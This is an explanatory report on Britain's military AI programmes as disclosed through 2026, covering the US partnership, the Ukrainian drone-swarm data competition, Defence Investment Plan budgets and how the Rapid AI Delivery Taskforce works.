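# Britain's AI defence programmes: what the government disclosed in September 2026

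## What did Britain disclose in September 2026?

In September 2026 the British government made two announcements about its work on artificial intelligence (AI) for defence. On 22 September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States. On 25 September the Ministry of Defence (MOD) invited British companies to compete for access to Ukrainian battlefield data, which they would use to train software for drone swarms. A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that a few people can direct many. The British armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, help with planning, recognise objects in pictures and steer uncrewed vehicles, and the MOD wants them to use much more of it.

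The details of the two September announcements came out in press releases and a speech, rather than in a single policy document. They build on the Defence Investment Plan, the MOD's spending plan of 30 June 2026, and on an AI agreement that Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August. Ministers attached no new money to either announcement, and much of what they described had not yet happened.

### The partnership with the United States

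Burnham had been Prime Minister for two months when he flew to New York for the UN General Assembly. His office, Downing Street, set out the partnership in a press release, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*. The partnership covers AI and autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, an MOD unit that dates from June 2026, would work with the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Downing Street expects the two offices to speed up the delivery of systems that both countries' forces can trust and use together, and to help Britain protect critical infrastructure such as sea lanes and air space.

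The wording makes it hard to tell how much of this exists. In the press release, the government announced "the launch of work" on a partnership. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, gave the subject one sentence and said "we are developing" it. But in his written statement in the press release he referred to "our new defence partnership", as if the two countries had already concluded one. The partnership is probably still a statement of intent between two offices, because Downing Street named no projects, budget or dates. Stan (2026), in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*, for the technology site The Next Web, also noted that Burnham gave no further detail in the speech.

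The same press release reported one event that had already happened. The previous week, a British-made undersea drone had fired a torpedo in UK waters, which the UK government said was a first for either country. The two navies carried out the firing under AUKUS, an existing pact between Britain, the United States and Australia. It is evidence that the countries can build such systems together, but it did not result from the new partnership, although a reader who skims the headline could easily think it did.

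Burnham made two other promises in New York related to AI and security. He asked security chiefs to begin work on a National Centre for Information Defence, which would detect hostile states' disinformation campaigns, identify who was behind them and disrupt them. He expects AI to multiply the threat of disinformation. He also said he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards a single set of global principles and standards for developing it safely. Hours earlier, as Stan reported, President Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI. That disagreement need not hurt the defence partnership, which requires only that two offices cooperate. It is a much bigger problem for the standards, because the United States is a G20 member and holds the presidency until Britain takes over.

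### The drone-swarm competition

Three days later the Ministry of Defence opened its competition with a press release, *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. It offered up to 12 UK companies access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian body that holds labelled imagery from the war, and asked them to propose how they would use it. Their software might, for instance, keep a swarm working after it loses communications or satellite navigation. The Kyiv Independent's *Up to 12 UK companies to gain access to Ukraine's battlefield data* and Defense News both date the announcement to 25 September, though some accounts place it on 28 September.

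The government had already promised this access a month earlier in another press release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, on the day Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed their agreement. In September, the MOD also said how many companies could take part, which four areas of drone software it wanted proposals on, and that Taskforce RAID would run the work and choose the companies within weeks.

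Ministers also called the access a world first. It is the first time a foreign country can use the platform on which Ukraine trains its own AI, but Ukraine had shared combat training data with allies before, as Livingstone (2026) reported from Kyiv for Defense News in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Livingstone also listed conditions that the British press release leaves out. Ukraine's defence ministry said that it removes identifying details and delays the data's release, and that British companies cannot download the underlying dataset.

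By the end of September, the agreement with Ukraine had been signed and the competition was open, but the rest was still a forecast. The Ministry of Defence promised at the top of its press release that new swarms "will be made in Britain", but further down it wrote only that the competition "could see the creation of" suitable AI models. The second statement is the better guide, because a model is software, and a company that trains a good one has not yet built a drone, let alone a swarm that the Royal Navy or the Army can use. The ministry gave no contract value and no date for any such swarm to enter service.

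The MOD wrote in its press release that swarms would identify targets and reach decisions "always with appropriate human involvement". The Kyiv Independent reported this as "limited human involvement", which is a different claim. The mistake is understandable because the MOD did not explain in the release how much involvement it considers appropriate.

The names of the bodies involved are also confusing. Taskforce RAID, which leads the competition, sits inside the MOD and reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is a separate body, and the MOD described the two as working jointly. Its purpose seems to be broader, since the MOD credited it with turning the government's ambitions for AI into real capability and with helping to reindustrialise the country. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, called the competition "the Prime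 Minister's AI Taskforce delivering". His post is in the Cabinet Office and the business department, outside the MOD. Livingstone quoted only Narayan's next sentence, which refers to "the Taskforce", so readers of that article alone can't tell which one he meant. The MOD did not say who belongs to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce or what it costs. A third, separate body is the UK Uncrewed Systems Taskforce, which the government said in June it would build to develop new ways of fighting with and against drones.

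Nothing else the MOD published between 23 and 28 September seems to disclose more about its AI programmes. It put out at least nine other items, on subjects including a new Royal Air Force space squadron, a submarine's sea trials, apprenticeships, defence spending in Scotland and military support for Saudi Arabia, and none has AI in its title.

### What armed forces use AI for

The Chief of the Defence Staff is Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton. Below him, the military commands organise and train the forces. The Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force are the best known, and others handle work that cuts across the services, such as cyber operations. On 1 December 2026 the MOD launched a Homeland Joint Command to coordinate the military response to hybrid threats against Britain, the news agency AFP reported in *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private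 finance*, published by The Straits Times. In the AI programmes, the commands set the priorities for the problems that Taskforce RAID works on.

In June 2026, Knighton explained what he wants from AI in the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He argued mainly that it can help with intelligence, because a modern headquarters has more information than its staff can read, including satellite images, intercepted signals, field reports, supply records and online posts. Software can search all of it for patterns and oddities, and suggest what a commander might do next. Knighton said that the United States had used Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, in planning its campaign in Iran, and that this had allowed it to find and strike targets faster than older methods might have. He also suggested that if Russia had had such a tool in 2022, it might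 have found Ukraine's air defences in time to destroy them, even though Ukraine had moved and hidden them just before the invasion. This is speculation, but it illustrates his concern, since he believes the side that adopts the technology faster will win.

Planning is the next step after intelligence. Staff officers work out which units go where, with what supplies and in what order, then have to redo much of this when the enemy does something unexpected. The government wants AI to produce good plans quickly and make them easier to change.

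Recognising objects is the use closest to the Ukrainian data. People first mark the tanks, guns and drones in many pictures. A model then labels the same pictures, a training program compares its labels with the human ones and adjusts the model to reduce the errors, and engineers test the result on pictures not used in training. According to the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian system trained on the Avengers data can detect 70% of all targets in real time. That would be useful to a drone operator who has to watch a screen for hours. But at that rate the system misses three targets in ten, and the figure does not measure how often it marks something that is not a target, which matters at least as much when the system is used to aim a weapon.

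AI can also steer vehicles. A remotely controlled drone needs a pilot and a radio link, which jamming can cut. Onboard software lets the drone carry on if the link is cut, and in a swarm it lets each vehicle adjust its route and task to what the others are doing. The Ministry of Defence wants to use its swarms for resupply, precise strikes and submarine hunting.

In November the Royal Navy agreed to buy software for its commandos from Arondite, a British company. The program, Cobalt, joins their sensors, uncrewed vehicles and data feeds into one system, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite*. Arondite won another contract on 2 December as part of work that Taskforce RAID leads, the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. That contract should let the MOD replace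 one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the underlying systems, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. This may be one of the more practical items on the list, given how fast the models change.

The Army is buying AI for training too. In July the MOD signed a 15-year contract with a group of companies under Raytheon UK for a digital "Combat Laboratory", which will simulate battles and analyse how units perform in them. According to the UK government's *AI battle lab to prepare British Army for modern warfare*, up to 60,000 soldiers a year will use it. Armed forces also use AI to predict which parts of an engine or a vehicle will fail, so that mechanics can replace them beforehand. Knighton hopes for even more from research and development, where he thinks AI could greatly shorten the years it now takes to develop new equipment.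 He said Britain is "not there yet" on adapting equipment as quickly as the war in Ukraine has required.

### How the government got here

The September announcements followed a series of decisions that began under an earlier prime minister. Three people served as Defence Secretary, the minister in charge of the MOD, during that period.

| Date | Event | Prime Minister | Defence Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
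| 2 June 2025 | Strategic Defence Review | Keir Starmer | John Healey |
| 10 June 2026 | Launch of Taskforce RAID | Keir Starmer | John Healey |
| 11 June 2026 | Healey resigns | Keir Starmer | Dan Jarvis |
| 30 June 2026 | Defence Investment Plan | Keir Starmer | Dan Jarvis |
| 20 July 2026 | Change of prime minister | Andy Burnham | Wes Streeting |
| 24 August 2026 | AI agreement with Ukraine | Andy Burnham | Wes Streeting |
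| 22 September 2026 | US partnership announcement | Andy Burnham | Wes Streeting |
| 25 September 2026 | Drone-swarm competition | Andy Burnham | Wes Streeting |

Most of the ideas come from the Strategic Defence Review. In February 2025, in the UK government's *Defence Secretary's speech on Defence Reform*, Healey described the review as one of two large programmes of change that the new Labour government had begun in its first month. The other was a reorganisation of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which he thought necessary to carry out the review's recommendations. When Starmer launched the finished review at a Glasgow shipyard, the government promised more than £1 billion for digital and cyber warfare, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber and digital get over £1bn to enhance UK’s national security*. The money was to pay for a new command for cyber and electromagnetic operations and for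 the Digital Targeting Web, a planned set of linked systems that passes information from sensors to decision-makers to weapons. More broadly, the reviewers claimed that whoever gets new technology to the troops first will win. The MOD took this up in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which treated AI as one of the keys to stronger and safer forces and tied its adoption to good governance.

But the review could only make recommendations, and the detailed spending plan took another year. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against drone warfare, calls the plan "long-delayed". Shortly before the plan came out, Starmer announced Taskforce RAID during London Tech Week. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, Healey sent a memo to the whole department at the same time, telling staff to treat AI as a core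 part of how Britain deters and fights, and to look for places where it could help.

Healey resigned the next day. PoliticsHome's *Dan Jarvis Appointed Defence Secretary After John Healey Resigns* (2026) reported that he had seen how much extra money Starmer intended to spend on defence and thought it far too little. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, also resigned, partly for the same reason. That left Jarvis, the new defence secretary, to publish the Defence Investment Plan less than three weeks into the job.

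*The Defence Investment Plan* contains the firm funding commitments. The UK government puts total defence investment at £298 billion over four years, and the plan gives Taskforce RAID and several other AI programmes their own budgets. It also lists AI-enabled swarms as one of the four problems that Taskforce RAID has to work on. The September competition was therefore a first concrete step in work the government had decided to fund in June, although the MOD did not say whether the taskforce's budget would cover the competition.

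Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July, three weeks after the plan came out, and made Streeting Defence Secretary. There is little sign that he reopened the plan. His ministers were still quoting the £298 billion figure in December, and Taskforce RAID kept its name and role. Diplomacy around the programme increased. Within five weeks of taking office, Burnham was in Kyiv to sign the agreement with Zelenskyy, and a month after that he was in New York.

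The Kyiv agreement came with some small pilot projects, and the UK government again slightly overstated their progress. It wrote in August that several pilots "have been rolled out" with three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, but then said that the first of the technology was "about to be rolled out" at a defence site. That technology uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that can detect intruders, by which the government meant both hostile agents and protesters. In a second project, the two countries will explore low-power chips for drones and robots, but the government promised no product.

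The people in charge have not changed since the summer. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that Luke Pollard and Lord Coaker kept their posts as ministers in the MOD under Streeting, while Jarvis became Security Minister, a post he had held before. Knighton has served as Chief of the Defence Staff under all three defence secretaries of 2026. Healey, who had resigned as a minister because the defence budget was too small, returned to government as Chancellor of the Exchequer and now runs the Treasury, which has to fund that budget. On 1 December AFP reported, in The Straits Times, that the government had put off explaining how it would cover a shortfall in the plan.

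## How much is Britain spending on military AI?

Britain plans to spend £300 million over four years on programmes that the MOD labels as AI, or about 0.1% of its defence budget. The real total is probably several times larger, because the MOD also pays for AI as part of ships, aircraft, drones and targeting systems. The MOD has not published a figure for its total AI spending.

The numbers come from the Defence Investment Plan, which covers ten years but gives detailed figures only for the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. The MOD may have revised the plan since June. The plan's government web page still showed no update on 29 July, but on 1 September Drone Wars UK linked to a copy at a different government address from the first upload, so the MOD has probably replaced the file at least once. The first version named four investments under AI.

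| Programme | Purpose | Four-year sum |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | Getting AI into military use quickly | £100m |
| Project FRONTIER and other enablers | Decision-support applications built on advanced AI | £100m |
| Land AI C2 (command and control) | Applications that help commanders decide faster | £80m |
| AI for underwater dominance | Handling the data from underwater surveillance | £20m |
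| Total | | £300m |

The £0.3 billion averages £75 million a year and is 0.1% of the MOD's total budget of £297.7 billion for the period. Over the same four years, the MOD plans to spend £120 million on Wi-Fi at its bases, more than it has given Taskforce RAID.

Taskforce RAID's money looks the safest of the four, because the Ministry of Defence has ringfenced it. The ministry's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page gives the same £100 million figure. Project FRONTIER's share is less certain, because its £100 million also has to cover the unnamed "other enablers". None of the sums is binding, as the UK government calls the figures indicative in its notes to the plan and warns that it may defer, re-scope or cancel programmes.

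The government also announced £115 million for protection against threats from AI, according to *Fresh funding aimed at UK Armed Forces' transformation*, a page from the defence industry's trade body, ADS. That money is separate from the four lines above and covers areas such as biosecurity and the risks from autonomous AI agents.

### AI inside other programmes

The MOD expects AI to feature in several much larger programmes. The Digital Targeting Web has £1.8 billion. Project ASGARD, the British Army's AI-assisted system for finding and striking targets, has £370 million. The Hybrid Navy, a planned mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels, has £1.5 billion. Another £300 million is for starting to develop autonomous jets that would fly alongside the RAF's fighters. Together these come to almost £4 billion, about 13 times the total for the four AI lines.

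Much of that money will buy things other than AI. An autonomous jet, for example, needs an airframe and an engine as well as software to fly it. The MOD does not say how much of each programme's budget is for AI, and it might struggle to, because a single contract can cover both a sensor and the software that interprets its data.

A table on new technology elsewhere in the plan comes closer to a total. The MOD has promised to spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technologies, and it breaks that spending down by type. "AI and autonomy" gets £380 million in 2026-27, £700 million the next year, then £1.2 billion and £1.3 billion in the two years after that. The total is about £3.6 billion, or 1.2% of the defence budget. The category is still too broad, and the MOD doesn't define it. Uncrewed systems have their own row, worth about £1 billion, so it's hard to know which drones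 the MOD counted in each row.

The true figure for AI is probably between £300 million and £3.6 billion. It could be higher if the MOD is buying a lot of AI in programmes it keeps out of the plan. The plan's published headings add up to about £262 billion, leaving about £36 billion of the budget unlisted, partly because some of it is sensitive.

About 70% of the "AI and autonomy" money falls in the last two of the four years, so much of the growth has been promised but not yet delivered.

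### The £5 billion for autonomous systems

In June, ministers often cited a figure of "over £5 billion" for autonomous systems, but most of that money pays for vehicles and weapons rather than AI. The largest items are at least £1.3 billion for the Hybrid Navy's fleet and £1.1 billion for clearing sea mines with uncrewed equipment. The figure also includes £400 million for cheap, expendable systems and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces, £310 million for surveillance drones and £310 million for a drone centre in Swindon.

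The items with a price add up to roughly £4.8 billion. Three others, including the Uncrewed Systems Taskforce, have no price and may account for the rest of the £5 billion. None of the four AI lines is on the list. Some of the money will certainly pay for AI, since an uncrewed submarine out of radio contact has to navigate by itself. But the £5 billion also covers one-way attack drones, which can fly to fixed coordinates with very little AI.

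Politicians described the money as drone spending too. The Ministry of Defence's text of Jarvis's statement to Parliament lists £5 billion for "strike, protector and surveillance drones". Starmer spoke of drones and autonomous weapons, but IBTimes UK called this a "Drone and AI Investment" in the headline of *UK Goes All-In On Modern Warfare*.

Drone Wars UK listed "£5bn for military drones" and "Over £5bn for military AI systems" as two separate items. It gave no source for the AI figure, which appears in neither the plan's summary nor its AI chapter. The plan's foreword has £5 billion for "advanced uncrewed systems" and its summary has £5 billion for "autonomous systems", so the group may have counted the same money twice. That is a guess, and the AI figure is best ignored until someone can trace it.

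The Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* announced an earlier £5 billion package in June 2025, with more than £4 billion for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for directed energy weapons, such as lasers. This package and the one in the 2026 plan cover much the same years, so they probably overlap heavily. If so, the 2026 plan added something like £1 billion for autonomous systems to what the government had already promised.

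### Conflicting figures for the digital programmes

The plan gives two figures for the Digital Targeting Web. A spending table shows £1.8 billion over the four years, while the list of main investments just below it shows £740 million. The MOD does not explain the difference, but other programmes also have two figures. Project CORVUS, which will supply the Army's new surveillance drones, has £450 million in the table and £310 million of "additional" investment in the list. The Typhoon fighter has £5.4 billion in one place and "a further £1.1bn" in the other. The tables seem to show the whole cost and the lists only the new money, which would make the £740 million part of the £1.8 billion.

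The trade association techUK read it in much the same way, adding the £740 million to £1 billion that the government agreed after the Strategic Defence Review. The total is £1.74 billion, close to the figure in the table. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, for the defence publisher Janes, called the whole £1.8 billion "additional", a word that the MOD did not use for it. She also counted £420 million for the Digital Backbone as funding for the Digital Targeting Web. The MOD does list that sum among its investments for the web, but the spending table lists the two programmes separately.

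The Digital Backbone is the underlying network and computing infrastructure on which the Digital Targeting Web will run. The plan's figure for the backbone is £5.5 billion, which Rozouvan also gives. techUK describes the £420 million as a top-up that brings the backbone to £1.8 billion by 2030, but £1.8 billion is the plan's figure for the Digital Targeting Web, one row higher in the same table, so techUK probably read the wrong row. techUK also says the backbone has had five years of setbacks and delays, which it blames on, among other things, confusion about the programme's purpose and who had authority over its design.

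The web and the backbone add up to £7.3 billion, but the MOD gives £7.5 billion for the two together, and rounding can't explain all of the difference. The gap of about £200 million matches the combined budgets of Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER. AI has a chapter in the plan but no row in its summary table, so the MOD may have included the two programmes in the £7.5 billion.

### Is the money enough?

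Most of the argument has been about the defence budget as a whole. A Treasury offer of an extra £13.5 billion over the four years prompted Healey's resignation, IBTimes UK reported, and Jarvis then secured £15 billion. According to The National's *Britain's £15bn defence reset prepares for age of robot warfare* (2026), much of the £1.5 billion difference was to go on drones. Only £11.6 billion of the £15 billion is new cash, according to an MOD official quoted in Shephard Media's *UK Defence Investment Plan*. The other £3.4 billion comes from moving costs, such as security guarantees for Ukraine, from the MOD's budget to the Treasury's.

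The best evidence on whether the plan is affordable comes from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. It published its findings on 25 November and summarised them in *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain*. In June 2025 the MOD expected its costs to exceed its budget by £1.4 billion. A more detailed count that year raised the estimate to £28.8 billion. By February 2026 the MOD had drafted a cheaper plan that was still £18.3 billion over budget. The Treasury's money and further cuts had reduced the gap to £1.2 billion by the time the plan came out.

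The plan nearly balances because the MOD reduced or postponed spending on equipment, accommodation and training. The MOD expects these savings to leave gaps in what the forces can do and make them less ready to fight, but it still considers the plan broadly affordable until 2030. However, the National Audit Office found in *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* that the MOD's procurement arm was already operating unsustainably and that the MOD had limited assurance it could deliver everything in the plan. The auditors left the question of whether Britain should spend more on defence to ministers.

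Drone Wars UK thinks the government is spending far too much and objects to the cuts to other departments. Each department has to give up at least 1% of its capital budget, which pays for long-term investment, according to Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026). The government asked the transport and energy departments for more. Drone Wars UK cites a Transition Security Project estimate that energy will lose about £3.9 billion and transport £2.4 billion.

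On AI, techUK was more worried about delivery than about the amount of spending. It thought the plan included too little long-term investment in emerging technologies, but above all it wanted the MOD to turn its promises into funded programmes that companies could bid for. It also complained that delays in appointing decision-makers were holding up contracts. Its members hope to win those contracts, but the auditors' findings on procurement suggest that its concerns have some merit.

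### The savings and the autumn Budget

The MOD also has to find £10.7 billion of efficiency savings by 2029-30. The plan has a separate target of saving at least £10 billion over a decade through better procurement, though the two probably overlap. The largest parts of the £10.7 billion are £3.7 billion from procurement and supply chains and £3.3 billion from the workforce. Digital savings account for only £0.2 billion, even though the MOD wants to automate at least a fifth of its personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028. Some of the workforce savings may also depend on that automation.

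The National Audit Office found that the MOD had mature plans for only £2.4 billion of the total, less than a quarter. To help find the rest, the MOD has a fund for changes that cost money now and save it later, such as paying staff to leave or ending contracts early. The plan describes this fund as a one-off £500 million in one chapter and as £500 million a year in another, a difference of £1.5 billion over four years.

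The MOD has not divided all of the savings among individual programmes, so nobody outside it can tell how much, if any, would come from AI. Cutting the four AI lines would save little because they are so small. The larger programmes that contain AI are more exposed. The auditors found that the MOD already expects its capital spending to exceed both budget and contingency in the first two years. The plan sets aside no capital contingency for 2026-27. Programmes that have barely started are often the easiest to postpone when money runs short, and most of the spending on AI and autonomy is due after those two years.

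Healey, by then Chancellor, said on 28 October that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill a £4.7 billion gap in the plan, according to Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026). This is probably a different gap from the auditors' £1.2 billion. The auditors compared the MOD's costs with its budget, whereas Healey seems to have meant the money the Treasury needs to pay for that budget. If other departments cover the £4.7 billion, that gap should not force the MOD to cut its AI programmes. It is not clear that the autumn Budget changed any of the AI figures.

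## How does the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce work?

Taskforce RAID can hire people, spend money and sign contracts with fewer approvals than the rest of the MOD needs. It works on four military problems in bursts of six to nine months, and the MOD wants it to get AI to the forces before the technology goes out of date. By early December 2026 it had partners and a role in one publicly announced contract, but no measured results that outsiders could check.

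### Why the MOD wanted a faster route

The MOD's usual buying process suits equipment that lasts for decades. Officials write down what they need, estimate the cost, seek approval, hold a competition, negotiate a contract and test what the company delivers. A delay of a few years is expensive for a warship, but the ship is still useful when it arrives, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before anyone signs the contract.

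Knighton illustrated the speed of change with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. AI models scored about 9% when the test came out in January 2025. In June 2026 the best model, which Anthropic had released the day before his speech, scored almost 60%, according to the UK government's transcript. He concluded that the MOD should update its assumptions about AI every six months.

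Healey, Knighton and other leaders wrote in that day's memo to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months. They didn't say how they measured capability, but Knighton used a similar figure in his speech for the length of task that a model can complete by itself. If that trend held, the models on sale at the end of a two-year purchase could handle tasks 64 times as long as the models on sale at the start could. This is an extrapolation, but even a much slower trend would leave the MOD with an outdated product.

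The department does not have a good record of buying things on time. In his foreword to the Defence Investment Plan, Jarvis wrote that 47 of the 49 major projects Labour inherited were late or over budget. He had a political reason to stress this, and many of those projects were probably ships, vehicles and aircraft rather than software.

Slow buying also affects which companies remain as suppliers. For *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, an article on the technology news site Sifted, Coulter (2026) spoke to Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean. Beddis said that when a contract takes months or years to negotiate, a start-up goes without the revenue it needs to grow and raise more capital. Meanwhile, the armed forces often get free trials from these companies, which he thought unsustainable. Andy Bloxham, of the investment firm Foresight Group, warned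 that many of the most promising companies would run out of money or look for other customers.

### Powers and money

Taskforce RAID reports directly to Knighton, whereas most units of this kind would sit several levels down in the MOD. Knighton said that it can recruit outside the standard process and spend without going through several layers of approval. The team, which he has told to "escalate, don't percolate", can take a problem straight to senior decision-makers if another part of the department blocks its work.

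At the launch, the UK government described these powers as exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, but did not list the controls or state any limit on what the taskforce can approve by itself. That makes it hard to judge how much freedom it has. The taskforce still has to follow the MOD's AI policies and its assurance processes, which check that a system is safe and works as intended. Knighton also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group with expertise in frontier AI, ethics and military operations. He argued that the MOD should be willing to take greater risks where the opportunity is greater.

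If the taskforce's ringfenced £100 million were split evenly over four years and four problems, each sprint of six to nine months would get roughly £3 million to £5 million. That could pay for software, engineers and trials, but not for a large fleet of drones.

A sprint gives the team a deadline by which it should have something the forces can use. The taskforce can speed up an existing project or start a new one. It then looks for suitable technology, tests it and tries to spread whatever works. On its web page for the taskforce, the Ministry of Defence promises to judge success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". This is a sensible aim, since technology that does well in a demonstration can easily go unused, but the ministry has not explained how it would measure the advantage.

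Companies can submit ideas through an "Industry Front Door" on the same page, but the MOD warns that this is not a procurement process and that it may not reply to everyone. Any competition will go through "the appropriate commercial channels", so the faster route may start only after someone in the MOD has decided to buy.

### The four challenge sets

The MOD calls the taskforce's four problems "challenge sets" and has described each only briefly. Some of the services already run similar projects, which help show what the software might do.

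Automated planning starts with information that a military staff already uses, such as the commander's aim, the location and condition of each unit, supplies, maps and intelligence. Knighton wants to begin with "multi agentic" software, in which several AI programs each do part of a larger job. One might schedule transport, another might check whether there is enough fuel, and a third might look for conflicts between their answers. Together they would produce a draft plan for staff officers to correct and a commander to approve. If a bridge were then destroyed, the staff could update that fact and run the software again instead of redoing days of work.

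The first users will be at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas. Knighton complained that military headquarters have "ballooned" over the past 20 to 30 years. He described them as people enabled by technology and said he wanted "technology enabled by people" instead. This sounds like a plan for smaller staffs, though he gave no numbers.

The Royal Air Force has a related programme, Project BOYD, which applies AI to planning for command and control. The UK Defence Journal, citing a parliamentary answer by Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, reported that the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office is running it as a series of demonstrators. The project shares its name with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot whose ideas Knighton discussed in his speech. Boyd thought that a force that observes and decides faster than its enemy can leave it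 reacting to a situation that has already changed.

Intelligence fusion deals with an earlier stage of the same work. A satellite image, an intercepted radio message and a soldier's report may all refer to one missile launcher, but they arrive in different formats and at different times. The software has to match them, combine them into one entry, and estimate where the launcher is and how certain that location is. Analysts and commanders would then get a single combined picture, along with predictions of what the enemy might do next. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, if two reports come from the same original source but the software treats them as independent, it will overstate the certainty of its estimate. The MOD therefore asks for "a high degree of assurance" as well as speed.

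Knighton admitted that the MOD should already be doing this and blamed old computer systems for the difficulty. He said AI had cut identification and response times from weeks to hours in the military intelligence work of cyber and specialist operations. But he gave this as an example of what the forces were already doing, so it isn't a result of the taskforce's work.

The challenge on "denied and degraded environments" is about places where an enemy jams radio or satellite signals. The MOD describes something closer to a live map of the signals than to the jam-resistant equipment the name suggests. Sensors pick up transmissions from radios, radars and jammers. Software separates the overlapping signals, compares them with known types of equipment and estimates where each one comes from. A signals officer could use the map to choose a clear frequency, a pilot to avoid a radar, and a commander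 to decide whether to attack a jammer.

The RAF is already applying AI to this kind of data in Project DEEP THOUGHT, according to UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*, which cites the UK Defence Journal. The spread of drones has greatly increased the number of signals, making them harder for people to sort by hand.

The remaining challenge set, AI-enabled swarms, produces physical action rather than a picture or a plan. The software combines an operator's instructions with what each vehicle detects, assigns tasks and routes to the whole group, and reports possible targets back to the operator. Knighton sees swarms as a way to add numbers that Britain's existing forces can't provide.

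Knighton told his audience of technologists that perhaps only one of the four, swarms, would seem difficult to them. He said the technology for the other three exists but the MOD still isn't using it. If he is right, most of the taskforce's job is to get past obstacles inside the department, so its special powers matter more than any particular piece of software.

### Rowden, Arondite and the "Sovereign Harness"

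The government named one company at the launch, Rowden, a British engineering firm in the taskforce's "first wave of partners". It did not say what Rowden would build, but mentioned that the firm had recently received £25 million from the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, to create 500 jobs. That investment came before the launch, so the jobs are not a result of the taskforce.

Arondite's December contract is worth £3.1 million and covers a project called Sovereign Harness. The project will add two AI capabilities to Cobalt, software that British commandos and the Army's 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. Although Taskforce RAID leads the work, Arondite won the contract through a separate £180 million scheme, according to the Cabinet Office. Sovereign AI, a government programme that invests in British AI companies, runs the scheme, so the money probably comes from that programme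 and not from the taskforce's £100 million.

The scheme makes the government an early customer for start-ups and other small firms. The firms develop a product for a particular public-sector problem, test it in real conditions and keep the intellectual property. According to the Cabinet Office's notes, the scheme is meant for technology at the demonstrator stage, so Arondite's harness is for testing and may not yet be ready for general service. The next round is due to open on 7 December.

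In AI, a harness is the system around a model. The defence company Thales (2026) says it includes the data, security, monitoring, human oversight and operating procedures that let a military rely on the model. Thales recommends that the MOD concentrate on harnesses rather than models. It has an interest in saying so, because large defence suppliers are well placed to sell harnesses, but the argument makes sense when the best model changes every few months.

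Arondite's design is not public, but software of this type usually works roughly as follows. Suppose a commando officer asks for a summary of all drone sightings near a beach. The harness checks which data the officer may see, collects it and puts the request into the format that the chosen model requires. It then converts the model's answer into a standard form for the officer's screen and records which model produced it. To change the model, engineers only have to build or adjust one connection, without altering the sensors, maps or screens.

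This makes it easier to replace a model, but someone still has to check that the new one is good enough. A model that writes better summaries may be worse at reading coordinates. Without a quick way to test the new model, checking it could take months, even if the switch itself took an afternoon. In its June memo, the Ministry of Defence said it would work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on ways to evaluate any model quickly for any task.

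There is a political reason to want models that the MOD can swap. Some people in Westminster fear that Britain depends too heavily on American technology, and that an unreliable ally could use a "kill switch" to cut it off, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Ministers say the harness should reduce reliance on a few providers, LBC reported. It is likely to reduce reliance on individual companies, but it is less clear that it will reduce reliance on the United States. The same June memo commits the MOD to seeking Washington's help to get access to the most advanced American models.

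Sovereign AI's other winner, Doubleword, might help with this. It received £2 million to give the government access over 18 months to leading open-weight models (which users can download and run themselves) on computers in Britain. But its contract is for government in general, and the Cabinet Office did not describe it as part of the taskforce's work. The MOD will also have to avoid becoming dependent on Arondite, since a harness that connects everything could be hard to replace. The promised "open" and "modular" design should help, if the final product has it.

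### Project FRONTIER and the Defence AI Centre

Taskforce RAID is supposed to produce results quickly, while Project FRONTIER and the Defence AI Centre provide for the longer term. Project FRONTIER's decision-support applications are meant for the whole MOD, including its secret networks. The plan also links the project to computing power, which the UK government calls a "critical limiting factor" for modern military equipment. The plan makes the Defence AI Centre the organisation that serves as the long-term home for the MOD's AI specialists and delivery.

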